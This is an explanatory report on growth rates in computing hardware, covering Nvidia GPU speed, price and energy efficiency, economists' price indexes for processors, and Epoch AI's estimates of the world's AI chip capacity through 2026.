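| Total | 1,000 times | 100% | 5,000 times | 103% |

Dally didn't give a number for complex instructions in the second talk, but the other factors imply it was about 13. In both versions, manufacturing contributed less than 10 percent a year.

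Smaller number formats help because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication by hand. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the work, and the energy it takes, to about a quarter. Nvidia's chips went from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4. Dally puts the gain at four times for each of the first two steps and "almost" four for the last. Those gains multiply to nearly 64, but he gives a total of 32.

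Complex instructions reduce the energy a chip uses to prepare for each calculation. Fetching an instruction, decoding it and collecting its numbers takes a GPU about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), by Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process. A single multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so a chip that does one pair at a time uses 20 times as much energy on preparation as on arithmetic. A tensor core instruction does 64 multiplications and 64 additions with 110 picojoules, plus the same 30 for preparation. The energy for each pair falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2, a 14-fold reduction, close to the factor in the table.

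The gain from sparsity comes with the most conditions. To get it, the developer has to set at least two of every four neighbouring weights in the model to zero, then retrain the model to recover lost accuracy. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave sparsity out of their main growth rates. Including it would raise those rates by about 10 percentage points, to 73 percent for FP16 and 61 percent for FP32.

The 5,000-fold gain compares one die doing 32-bit arithmetic in 2012 with two dies doing 4-bit arithmetic in 2024. The 2012 chip peaked at about 4 trillion FLOP/s. The B200 reaches 62 trillion on its ordinary 32-bit cores, about 15 times as much, or growth of 26 percent a year. This comparison understates the improvement, since nobody buys a B200 for its 32-bit cores, but it gives an idea of how much of Huang's law comes from changing the kind of arithmetic.

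Dally measured the contribution of manufacturing by performance per watt, so his figure covers the energy saved by smaller transistors but not their greater number. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that transistor counts on AI chips doubled every 2.9 years, or 27 percent a year. The large arithmetic units inside tensor cores need those transistors, but Dally's breakdown counts their contribution under formats and instructions. Rahman, by contrast, lists higher transistor counts and better manufacturing first among the causes of progress. Dally's breakdown also leaves out power, although the power used by each year's best chips grew 8.6 percent annually. The breakdown is useful for ranking Nvidia's design choices, but its factors are not exact.

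### How much further can formats shrink?

Del Sozzo and colleagues mainly object that Huang's law can't continue in its present form, because chips can't keep switching to numbers with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more remain before a number is a single bit. If each doubled a chip's speed, the chip would end up four times as fast. Smaller formats have contributed about 33 percent a year so far, and a fourfold gain would sustain that rate for less than five years.

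Getting to 4 bits was already difficult. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so Nvidia's format attaches a shared 8-bit scale factor to every 16 numbers, which raises the average storage to 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia also cuts off the few extreme values so the 16 available values can be closer together where most of the numbers are. Dally says the result is almost as accurate as 6 bits.

When asked in Singapore what would come after 4 bits, Dally said chips could go "quite a bit less than four bits" and mentioned coding methods that average less than one bit per symbol. Such codes would save memory, but it's less clear that they would speed up the arithmetic, because a chip would normally have to decode the numbers before multiplying them. Dally conceded that "some of the easy things have been mined", though he expects several more doublings.

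Complex instructions offer even less room for further improvement. Dally estimates that preparation now takes only about 11 percent as much energy as the arithmetic, so removing it would allow roughly a tenth more work for the same energy. The two largest sources of the 5,000-fold gain are therefore nearly exhausted, though designers may find new ones.

Rubin is some evidence that they can. It doesn't go below 4 bits, yet its 4-bit peak without sparsity is 35,000 trillion FLOP/s, 2.5 times the 14,000 trillion of the previous year's B300. It is almost four times as fast as the B300 in 8-bit arithmetic but only 1.8 times as fast in FP16. Nvidia is evidently devoting more of the chip to the smaller formats.

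Del Sozzo and colleagues left 8-bit and 4-bit formats out of their study because speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, so they expected FP16 trends to apply to the smaller formats too. Rubin weakens that assumption, because its 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic. An FP16 series now understates recent progress for developers who have moved to smaller formats, while Huang's law overstates it for those who haven't.

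### Peak speed and delivered speed

All of these rates describe theoretical peaks. Nvidia calculates these peaks with the boost clock, a speed that a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. Memory is the larger problem, because a GPU has to fetch most of its data from separate chips.

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between the memory and the GPU each second. Across all 102 Nvidia GPUs, it grew 22.6 percent a year, far below the 62.3 percent for FP16 speed, so the ratio of speed to bandwidth rose by about 32 percent a year. The C870 could do 4.5 operations in the time it took to read one byte, while Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips can do about 290. A program that does fewer operations than that on each byte can't reach the chip's peak speed.

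Running a chatbot involves both extremes. When the user sends a long question, the GPU can process all of its words together, so it reads each of the model's weights once and uses it many times. Arithmetic speed is then the limit, so a higher peak helps. But the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the GPU has to read every weight again for each token. With a single user, it uses each weight for just one multiplication and one addition per token.

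A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte it reads. A Blackwell chip that reads 7.7 trillion bytes a second would therefore do 7.7 trillion operations a second, or about 0.3 percent of its FP16 peak. Operators use more of the chip's capacity by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. Dally explains that answering users together slows down each user's answer, and that each user also has separate data that the chip can't share among them.

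For this kind of work, a chip's speed grows with its memory bandwidth. Smaller number formats still help, since halving the bits per weight doubles the number of weights that arrive each second. In 2016, high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips and connects them to the GPU through a very wide link, more than doubled the best bandwidth in a single generation. Bandwidth on GPUs that use it has since grown 26.8 percent a year.

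Rubin's memory bandwidth is 19.2 trillion bytes a second, 2.5 times Blackwell's. Its FP16 speed rose by less, so the imbalance between computing speed and memory bandwidth has for once shrunk for 16-bit work. It hasn't changed for 4-bit work, because 4-bit speed also rose 2.5-fold.

Training a model typically uses 20 to 70 percent of the cores' peak performance, compared with 5 to 20 percent for common supercomputer programs, according to Epoch AI's 2023 study. The share for training may be rising. Epoch AI found that it grew by about 10 percent a year among 22 AI models with suitable data, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 0 to 20 percent.

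Software can also raise the delivered speed of existing chips. Nvidia's engineers had about a week to prepare the H100 for its first results in one round of MLPerf, an independent set of AI benchmarks. Six months later, the same hardware ran 2.5 to 3 times as fast. That gain exceeds two years of growth in peak speed at either of the rates for tensor cores, and none of the series above includes it.

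Delivered speed can therefore grow more slowly or faster than peak speed. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The capacity for running agents per unit of peak speed had therefore grown almost 1.8-fold. No comparable figures exist for the whole period since 2007, because today's benchmarks don't have results for the older chips.

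## What is the growth rate per dollar and per watt?

Speed per dollar on Nvidia's datacenter GPUs has grown about 31 percent a year in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) and 41 percent in 16-bit arithmetic (FP16). Both rates are well below the growth in speed, because prices have risen too. Speed per watt has grown faster, by about 45 percent a year in FP32 and 55 percent in FP16, because power use has risen less than prices. Older studies of graphics cards mostly found gains per dollar of 15 to 40 percent a year. Economists disagree much more about ordinary processors, and their price indexes for 2009 to 2013 imply gains of 6 to 72 percent a year.

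### Price falls and gains per dollar

Some researchers report how much more computing a dollar buys each year. Others report how quickly the price of a fixed amount of computing falls. The conversion is

gain per dollar = 1 ÷ (1 − price fall) − 1

If the price of computing capacity falls by a third in a year, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.667, or 1.5, times as much, which is a gain of 50 percent a year per dollar. The gap between the two percentages widens as the price fall gets larger. A 10 percent fall is an 11 percent gain, and a 50 percent fall is a 100 percent gain.

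The economists Baily, Byrne, Kane and Soto found that GPU speed grew 23 percent a year while GPU prices fell 1 percent. Speed per dollar therefore grew about 24 percent a year (1.23 / 0.99), and the price of a given speed fell about 19.5 percent. Del Sozzo and colleagues say the economists reported a 24 percent annual fall in the price of GPU speed, which would mean a gain of 32 percent per dollar. That 24 percent appears to be the gain per dollar rather than the fall in price.

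### Nvidia's datacenter GPUs

Release prices of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs rose 14.8 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, doubling about every five years, while FP16 speed grew 62.3 percent a year. Together, these rates imply that speed per dollar grew about 41 percent a year (1.623 / 1.148 = 1.414). Del Sozzo and colleagues' direct estimate is 40.8 percent.

In the table, the figures marked "about" come from dividing growth factors in this way. The others are the researchers' own estimates.

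| Growth per year | All datacenter GPUs | Best GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|
| Release price | 14.8% | 22.7% |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 40.8% | about 37.5% |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 31.3% | about 28.6% |
| Memory size per dollar | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Power (TDP) | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| FP16 speed per watt | about 55% | 55.4% |
| FP32 speed per watt | about 45% | about 45% |

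The fastest chips gained speed more quickly than the rest, but their speed per dollar grew more slowly because their prices rose much faster. Among these chips, FP16 speed per dollar ranges from 231 million to 50 billion FLOP/s, a 216-fold difference. Speed per watt varies about 1,100-fold.

The FP32 rates include TF32, so they would be lower for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The per-dollar growth rate closest to 50 percent is 49.7 percent, for FP16 with sparsity, which not every program can use.

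Buyers whose programs spend most of their time waiting for memory gained far less. Bandwidth per dollar grew 7.8 percent a year, so it takes more than nine years to double. High-bandwidth memory made GPUs faster but also more expensive, so it raised bandwidth per dollar much less than it raised bandwidth.

The price data are the weakest part of these estimates. Nvidia usually doesn't announce an official price for its best datacenter GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues found prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs, and for those, the trend over time explains only 54 percent of the variation in the logarithm of price. The growth rate would still be right if large customers always got the same percentage discount, but if their discounts grew, the true gain per dollar would be higher.

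The researchers also didn't adjust prices for inflation, which makes the gains look smaller. With inflation of 2.5 percent a year, for example, FP16 speed per dollar would have grown about 44 percent a year in constant dollars.

Power use grew slowly across the whole range partly because a standard plug-in card can draw only about 300 watts. Of the 102 GPUs, 60 have a thermal design power between 200 and 300 watts. The best chips aren't bound by that limit, and their power rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. The most efficient of all 102 GPUs reaches 2.5 trillion FP16 FLOP/s per watt, compared with at most 2.25 trillion among the best chips.

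For most buyers the purchase price matters more than the electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 1,100-watt chip for a year costs about $960, not counting cooling, while the most expensive GPU in the data costs $55,000. Speed per watt matters more to an operator whose building can't get more power.

### Earlier studies of graphics cards

In 2017 the research group AI Impacts examined the GPUs that offered the most computing per dollar. Using FP32 speeds and release prices, mostly from Wikipedia, it estimated that computing per dollar rose tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15 to 26 percent a year. It also found a tenfold gain in 12 years, or 21 percent a year, using archived pages from Passmark, a company that runs its own speed tests and lists current prices.

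Both rates were far below the long-run trend for computers in general. AI Impacts put that trend at a tenfold gain every four years over the previous quarter century, or 78 percent a year. It found no sign that progress had slowed between 2011 and 2017, so the difference may come partly from what the older studies measured.

Researchers at AI Impacts often got results they couldn't believe and then looked for the mistake. They warned that any errors left in their figures would tend to make the results look believable, because nobody had looked for those.

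AI Impacts' next study, *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), compared release prices with the prices that shops and resellers charged later. The market data consisted of 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs. To exclude brief sales of a few cards, the researchers dropped the cheapest 5 percent of prices in each period and tracked the best value among the rest. They also offered $20 to anyone who could find a GPU with a lower release price relative to its FP32 speed than the best one in their data, and nobody claimed it.

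A tenfold gain in FP32 performance per dollar took 12.5 years at release prices and 17 years at market prices. The market data start later, but that explains only part of the gap, because release prices from 2011 onward still give 13.5 years. Cryptocurrency miners pushed prices up in 2017, but market prices up to 2016 still give 16 years. AI Impacts preferred the market prices because they are closer to what people paid.

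Epoch AI published a larger study in 2022, covering 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. This equals growth of 33 percent a year, with an interval of 29 to 36 percent.

| Study | GPUs and prices | Number format | Gain per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best value, release prices | FP32 | 20% |
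| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best value, market prices | FP32 | 15% |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best value, market prices | FP16 | 26% |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best value, market prices | FP16 multiply-add | 67% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | All 470 GPUs | FP32 | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | FP32 | 40% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best-value GPU of each month | FP32 | 26% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 91 GPUs with FP16 speeds | FP16 | 35% |

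The number format makes the largest difference. The 67 percent rate is for combined multiplications and additions in FP16, the operation that tensor cores perform, and it covers only 2015 to 2020, when those cores first appeared. AI Impacts thought 16-bit arithmetic might have improved faster because it was catching up, as designers gave it more of the chip. Epoch AI objected that the even faster trend based on release prices for the same tensor-core operation rested on only nine data points.

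Among the GPUs Epoch AI studied, those used in machine learning doubled their speed per dollar every 2.07 years, a growth rate of about 40 percent a year. Part of that growth may come from AI researchers choosing better-value cards over time. The older cards in this group offered average value for their time and the newer ones were among the best, so the group improved faster than the market as a whole. The sample has only 26 GPUs, so the estimate is also imprecise, with an interval of 25 to 57 percent a year.

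Epoch AI's "top" GPUs, with a doubling time of 2.95 years, are those with the most speed per dollar in each month, while Del Sozzo and colleagues' best GPUs are the fastest regardless of price. The two groups can contain quite different products, since a cheap gaming card may be excellent value without being especially fast.

The effect of price also depends on whether the sample includes gaming cards. In Epoch AI's sample, which includes them, FP32 speed grew 35 percent a year and speed per dollar grew 33 percent, so prices rose only about 2 percent a year. For Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, FP32 speed grew 51 percent a year but speed per dollar grew only 31 percent, so higher prices offset their faster gains in speed. The two per-dollar rates are close, even though only the datacenter rate includes tensor cores.

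Epoch AI's latest figure, 49 percent a year for 2023 to 2025, is higher. It is weak evidence of a lasting rate because it depends on which chips customers chose as well as which were available, and because most of the gain came from the switch to Blackwell.

A rate of 50 percent per dollar appears in older work on ordinary computers. In Epoch AI's list of earlier estimates, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) found that instructions per second per dollar doubled every 1.7 years, which is 50 percent a year. Nordhaus (2001) found a doubling time of 1.6 years, or 54 percent a year. For floating-point operations, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated slower growth, with a doubling time of 2.3 years, or 35 percent a year.

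### Quality-adjusted price indexes

Economists usually approach the question through prices, by estimating how much the price of a processor would have changed if its quality had stayed the same. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price index, which tracks the prices that manufacturers receive, included a series for microprocessors until 2015. The series seems to have used the matched-model method, which keeps quality constant by following the price of the same model from one period to the next, then averages the changes across models.

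A matched-model price index works only if the prices of old models fall when better ones come out. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) showed that Intel mostly stopped cutting the list prices of its old models. Intel cut the price of every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of release, but it did so for only about 60 percent of those introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20 percent of those from 2010 to 2012. If old models keep their prices and a new one offers twice the performance for the same money, the index doesn't change.

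Byrne and colleagues therefore used a hedonic index, which compares different models and adjusts for their quality. They took Intel's list prices for 177 desktop processors with SPEC scores, and for each pair of neighbouring years they fitted

ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(performance) + *d* × *D* + error

Here *D* is 0 for prices in the first year and 1 for prices in the second, *b* measures how strongly price rises with performance, and *d* is the change in log price between the two years at the same performance. From 2009 to 2010, *d* was −0.438. Since e^−0.438 is 0.645, the price of a given level of performance fell about 35 percent.

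The preferred version uses only the prices from each model's first year on sale, because the list prices of older models are a poor guide to what most buyers paid. Intel may have given large customers growing discounts on older chips without changing its list prices. If it didn't, few people would have bought the older chips at those prices.

| Yearly change in price | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
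|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Adjusted for SPEC scores, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Adjusted for SPEC scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Adjusted for technical features, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

The indexes roughly agree until 2004 and then diverge. For 2009 to 2013, the official index implies that computing capacity per dollar grew 6 percent a year, while Byrne and colleagues' preferred index implies 72 percent. Including the prices of older models lowers the 72 percent figure to 37 percent.

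The 72 percent doesn't mean that a dollar bought 72 percent more SPEC performance each year. In these years *b* was about 2.6, so a chip 10 percent faster cost about 28 percent more. A given speed starts near the top of Intel's range, where extra performance is expensive, and soon becomes available in a cheap chip near the bottom. The price of that speed therefore falls faster than performance per dollar improves on the average chip.

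A simpler calculation uses two averages from the same work. SPEC throughput scores for new desktop processors rose 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013, and list prices for new processors fell 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013. Dividing 1.29 by 0.89 gives a gain of about 45 percent a year in performance per dollar. The periods don't match exactly, but Byrne and colleagues found no slowdown in the price decline towards the end.

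The preferred index also depends heavily on one year. The adjusted price fell about 64 percent between 2010 and 2011, which accounts for nearly half of the total decline from 2009 to 2013 on a logarithmic scale. In the other three years, the price fell by an average of 32 percent a year, which is a gain of 46 percent per dollar.

### Flamm's objection

The economist Kenneth Flamm came to the opposite conclusion in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2020). His matched-model index, built from Intel's list prices, fell more than 60 percent a year in the late 1990s but less than 10 percent a year after 2009. His hedonic index, which adjusts for chip features such as clock rate, number of cores, memory and power, also showed a marked slowdown.

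Flamm argues that Byrne and colleagues' steady price decline probably comes from leaving out features such as extra memory. A SPEC score may show what a processor is worth to its user, but these features also affect what it costs to make. A regression that includes only performance can misestimate the price of speed. Because newer chips are faster, that error also affects the estimated price change over time.

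Flamm used 10 million simulated chip sales to show that a regression that leaves out relevant features can overstate a price fall. The cost of making a given chip falls by $10 between two periods, and the later chips are also 500 units faster. A regression with the right features estimates a price fall of $10.22, but one with only speed and time estimates $75.24, because it values each unit of speed at $4.13 instead of $4. The extra 13 cents on 500 units adds $65 to the apparent price fall.

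The simulation shows that the error is possible, but not that it is large enough to explain the disagreement. The average simulated chip costs about $8,600, so $65 is less than 1 percent of its price. Byrne and colleagues' two indexes for 2009 to 2013, one adjusted for SPEC scores and the other for technical features, differ by 28 percentage points a year.

According to Byrne and colleagues, a price index that adjusts for technical features implies that processors didn't improve at all between 2010 and 2013, although their SPEC scores kept rising. The implied quality closely follows the clock rate, which had stalled. Flamm's version adds a separate term for each processor design, which should capture improvements that the clock rate misses. But when a new design first appears, its term can absorb any advantage it has in value for money, so that advantage never enters the price index. His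 index may therefore miss some of the same gains as a matched-model index.

Neither index is conclusive, but the official decline of 6 percent a year seems too slow, given that new chips were both faster and cheaper. The 45 percent from simple division is probably the most useful figure because it measures performance per dollar directly, without a regression.

Flamm also estimated how much of the fall came from manufacturing. Each new generation of manufacturing technology halved the area of a transistor, while the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly. The cost of a transistor falls 21 percent a year with a new generation every three years, as was usual until the mid-1990s, and 29 percent a year with one every two years. Transistors per dollar therefore grow 26 or 41 percent a year, so smaller transistors alone didn't account for growth of 50 percent a year, even at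 the faster pace.

The average area per transistor on Intel's actual chips shrank by 38 percent per generation, not 50 percent, between the technologies introduced around 2002 and in 2012. After 2014, the time between generations approached five years. Even if each generation still halved the cost, the gain per dollar would be only 15 percent a year.

### Energy efficiency

The best-known long-run estimate for energy comes from a 2011 paper by Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues. They found that the number of computations a computer can do per kilowatt-hour at full speed had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, or grown 54 percent a year. Electronic Design's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* (2016), an article based on the same research, puts the total improvement from the mid-1940s to 2000 at more than ten billion times. A ten-billion-fold gain over 55 years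 is 52 percent a year.

The trend had already slowed when the paper came out. Koomey explains in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that he hadn't looked at the years after 2000 separately. When he reanalysed the 2011 data, he found a doubling time of 2.6 years for that period, or 31 percent a year. In ten years, efficiency grows about 76-fold at the old rate and 14-fold at the new one. Koomey attributes the change to the end of Dennard scaling.

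The original paper gave no hint of the slowdown in the last ten years of its data, because it fitted a single line to more than sixty years. Its abstract, which Koomey reproduced in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*, gives a doubling time of 1.5 years and says of the trends that "we have every reason to believe that they will" continue.

FP16 speed per watt on Nvidia's GPUs has grown about 55 percent a year since 2007, which seems to be a return to the older rate, but much of that growth comes from tensor cores and the move to 16-bit numbers. On ordinary 32-bit cores, speed rose about 230-fold between the Tesla C870 of 2007 and the B300 of 2025, while power rose 6.4-fold, so speed per watt grew about 36-fold, or 22 percent a year. According to Epoch AI, Sun and colleagues found a similar rate in a 2019 study, with speed per watt doubling every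 three to four years, or growing 19 to 26 percent a year.

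## How fast is the world's total computing capacity growing?

The computing capacity of all the world's general-purpose computers grew about 58 percent a year from 1986 to 2007. The computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The number of silicon wafers that factories can process is growing much more slowly, at about 7 percent a year.

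Growth in the total is the product of two factors:

growth factor for total capacity = growth factor for the number of chips × growth factor for capacity per chip

Broadcom supplies Google with AI chips called TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined computing capacity of the TPUs it shipped doubled. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 21 percent more powerful than in the second quarter (2 / 1.65 ≈ 1.21).

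### All the world's computers, 1986 to 2007

In 2011 Martin Hilbert and Priscila López released an inventory of the world's capacity to store, communicate and compute information. They found that general-purpose computing capacity had grown 58 percent a year since 1986, doubling about every 18 months. In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (2012), they used updated data and put the rate at 61 percent.

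For each kind of device, the method multiplies the number in use by the number of instructions each can carry out per second, then adds up the results. The computing part of the inventory draws on about 300 sources, including phone subscription statistics, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers and historical speed tests of personal computers. General-purpose computers include laptops, servers, game consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. In 2007, personal computers made up 66 percent of general-purpose computing capacity, game consoles 25 percent and supercomputers 0.03 percent, according to Naik's research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

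The fastest processors gained 52 percent a year for most of this period. If the average device had improved as quickly, the number of devices would have grown only about 4 percent a year (1.58 ÷ 1.52 = 1.04). The number of computers in use grew much faster, so the average device must have improved more slowly than the fastest processors. This is expected because the total includes old machines that people still use and small devices such as phones.

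The growth rate also depends on which devices count as computers. Hilbert and López separately estimated the capacity of chips built for one kind of task (graphics chips, signal processors, and the microcontrollers in cars and household appliances) and found that it grew 86 percent a year. General-purpose computers' share of the combined capacity fell from 41 percent in 1986 to 3 percent in 2007, mostly because of the growth in graphics chips.

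The world's combined computing capacity rose from 730 trillion instructions per second in 1986 to 196 billion billion in 2007, or about 81 percent a year. Growth sped up from 63 percent a year in the first seven years to 87 percent in the next seven and 95 percent in the last seven. Some of that acceleration occurred because the fastest-growing group of devices made up more of the total each year.

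Hilbert and López meant their inventory of general-purpose computers to be complete, but they left simple logic circuits and many other components out of their inventory of specialised chips, since they only wanted to show that these chips had more capacity than general-purpose computers and that the gap was widening. Their figures measure what the hardware could do if it ran all the time. Naik cites an estimate from the same research that people used only 6 to 9 percent of the installed capacity of personal computers.

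The inventory stops in 2007, so it doesn't cover 2010 to 2017. Naik's notes suggest that by 2014 general-purpose capacity was 15 to 50 times its 2007 level, which is growth of 47 to 75 percent a year. That range comes from extending the old trend, not from a new count of devices. Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia chips' computing capacity begin in 2017, and its data on AI chip sales begin in 2022. So none of these sources can show whether the world's total grew by 50 percent a year while Rupp's transistor counts were growing at 56 percent.

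### How Epoch AI counts AI chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue but not the number of AI chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue. It starts with Nvidia's datacenter revenue from computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. It assumes that 95 to 99 percent of this is hardware sales, splits that amount among the types of chip on sale, and divides each share by the price of that chip. It estimates the number of Google's TPUs in a similar way from Broadcom's financial reports.

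Epoch AI then converts the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying the result by the number of chips. It uses 8-bit formats because AI companies now use them widely to train and run models. An A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as about 0.32 H100s, and a B300 counts as about 2.5. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025 at about $43,000 each, which comes to about $23 billion of revenue and 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

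The quality of the estimates varies by company. For the B300s in that quarter, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 461,000 to 638,000 chips. For Google's newest TPU it is 24,000 to 78,000, a threefold difference. The figures for Huawei and Amazon are rougher still. Huawei's estimates are round numbers that stay the same for several quarters, and Epoch AI warns readers not to take their ranges "too literally". Amazon's estimates have no ranges. Together, the two companies account for about 13 percent of the capacity sold in the third quarter of 2025.

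As with speed per dollar, an error in the assumed prices distorts the growth rate only if the error changes over time. If every price is 10 percent too high, the count is about 9 percent too low in every quarter, but the growth rate doesn't change.

An older estimate by Epoch AI provides a partial check. It divided Nvidia's revenue among chip types according to which chips were in known AI datacenters, and put Nvidia's installed capacity at the end of 2024 at 3.9 billion trillion FLOP/s in FP16, equivalent to about 3.9 million H100s. In the newer data, Nvidia's sales from 2022 to 2024 add up to 4.7 million H100 equivalents. The older estimate is lower partly because it leaves out Blackwell chips, which account for 0.5 million of the newer total, and subtracts chips that have probably failed. The two therefore agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because both use Nvidia's revenue.

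### Why the growth estimate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026, it estimated that growth had been about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Epoch AI calculated the January finding's figure of 3.3 by fitting a log-linear trend to the capacity sold in each quarter. It therefore measures growth in the flow, although the finding describes it as growth in "total available computing capacity", which sounds like a stock. The later rate also measures growth in the flow, so the difference between flow and stock can't explain why it is lower.

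Most of the difference comes from the start date. In the data behind the January estimate, growth was slow in 2022, when Nvidia's quarterly sales of computing capacity rose only 8 percent from the second quarter to the fourth. Then the H100 came into wide use, and the release of ChatGPT set off a surge in demand. Sales of Nvidia and Google chips rose 5.9-fold in the year to the fourth quarter of 2023. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, sales of all the chips in the data rose 4.2-fold, or 2.6-fold a year.

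A line fitted to those last seven quarters rises 2.7-fold a year, so Epoch AI could have reported a rate of about 2.7 in January if it had started its fit in 2024 instead of 2022. The remaining drop to 2.5 comes from newer sales and revisions to the data, and is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

Gaps in the data also affect the January rate. The series for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin only in 2024, so their sales enter the total all at once. A line fitted to quarterly sales over the 15 quarters up to September 2025 rises 3.9-fold a year with these companies and 3.5-fold without them. Epoch AI thinks the late start has little effect on the growth rate because these companies made less than 10 percent of AI chips at that point. They did account for about 9 percent of all the capacity sold from 2022 to the end of March 2024, but the growth rate is calculated from quarterly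 sales, and their share of sales in the first quarter of 2024 was 25 percent.

Epoch AI's table also includes the last quarter of 2025, but with Nvidia's sales only up to October 26. Including that quarter has the opposite effect, lowering the fitted rate from 3.9 to 3.4, which may explain why the published rate isn't higher.

Epoch AI found some signs that growth has continued to slow since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant. They could also reflect a pause between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Each Rubin will count as about nine H100-equivalents, compared with 2.5 for a B300, so quarterly growth may well jump when its sales appear. Part of that jump would come from the number format used in the comparison, since a Rubin equals only about four H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

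### Capacity sold and capacity in existence

The stock of chips can grow faster or more slowly than yearly sales. Its growth over a year is

growth in the stock = 1 + (capacity sold during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

if no chips fail or go out of use. Suppose a new type of chip goes on sale, and sales grow 2.5-fold every year from then on.

| Year | Capacity sold | Stock at the end of the year | Growth in the stock |
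|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 times |
| 3 | 6.25 | 9.75 | 2.79 times |
| 4 | 15.6 | 25.4 | 2.60 times |
| 5 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 2.54 times |

The stock grows faster than sales at first because it starts from almost nothing, and then its growth rate falls toward that of sales. After a long period of steady growth by a factor of *g*, the stock is

stock = latest year's sales × *g* ÷ (*g* − 1)

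The stock is then a fixed multiple of yearly sales, so both grow at the same rate. When *g* is 2.5, the multiple is 1.67, and 60 percent of all capacity is less than a year old.

AI chips haven't had a long period of steady growth. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly figures since 2022 gives a stock of 5.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of September 2024 and 16.5 million a year later. The stock grew 3.3-fold in that year, while quarterly sales grew 2.9-fold. Chips added during the year made up 70 percent of the final stock, a larger share than a long period of steady growth at 2.5-fold or 2.9-fold a year would have produced. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock tripled, apparently during 2025.

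The reverse happens when sales suddenly take off and there is already a large stock. In Epoch AI's sales data, the total capacity sold since the start of 2022 rose 5.6-fold during 2023, but this total leaves out all earlier chips. An older Epoch AI estimate puts Nvidia's installed capacity at the end of 2021 at roughly 330,000 H100 equivalents, more than all the capacity sold in 2022. Including it cuts the growth in 2023 to 3.1-fold, even though quarterly sales grew about sixfold. Including the old chips makes little difference by 2025, lowering growth in the year to September from 3.3-fold to 3.2-fold.

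That older estimate has the stock of Nvidia computing capacity growing 2.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2024, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.2 to 2.5. This is slower than the 3.3-fold growth in sales since 2022, mainly because the estimate includes the years of slower growth before the H100 and ends before Blackwell chips were in use.

Chip failures have little effect on these growth rates. Epoch AI assumed that a GPU lasts five years on average, and found the same growth of 2.3-fold a year when it tried three years and nine. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than five years old make up only about 1 percent of the total, so losing them changes little. Delays have a larger effect, because a chip may wait months for its datacenter to open, while sales figures count it as soon as it is sold.

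Sales of computing capacity and the total stock now seem to be growing at increasingly similar rates. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6-fold, a figure that probably counts all chips sold to date. If so, the stock was growing almost as slowly as sales by mid-2026.

### More chips or better ones?

Nvidia's figures in Epoch AI's sales data show how unevenly the two factors contribute. The table compares the third quarter of each year.

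| Third quarter | Chips sold | Capacity sold, in H100-equivalents | Capacity per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 | 0.33 |
| 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | 0.86 |
| 2024 | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | 0.78 |
| 2025 | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 | 2.30 |

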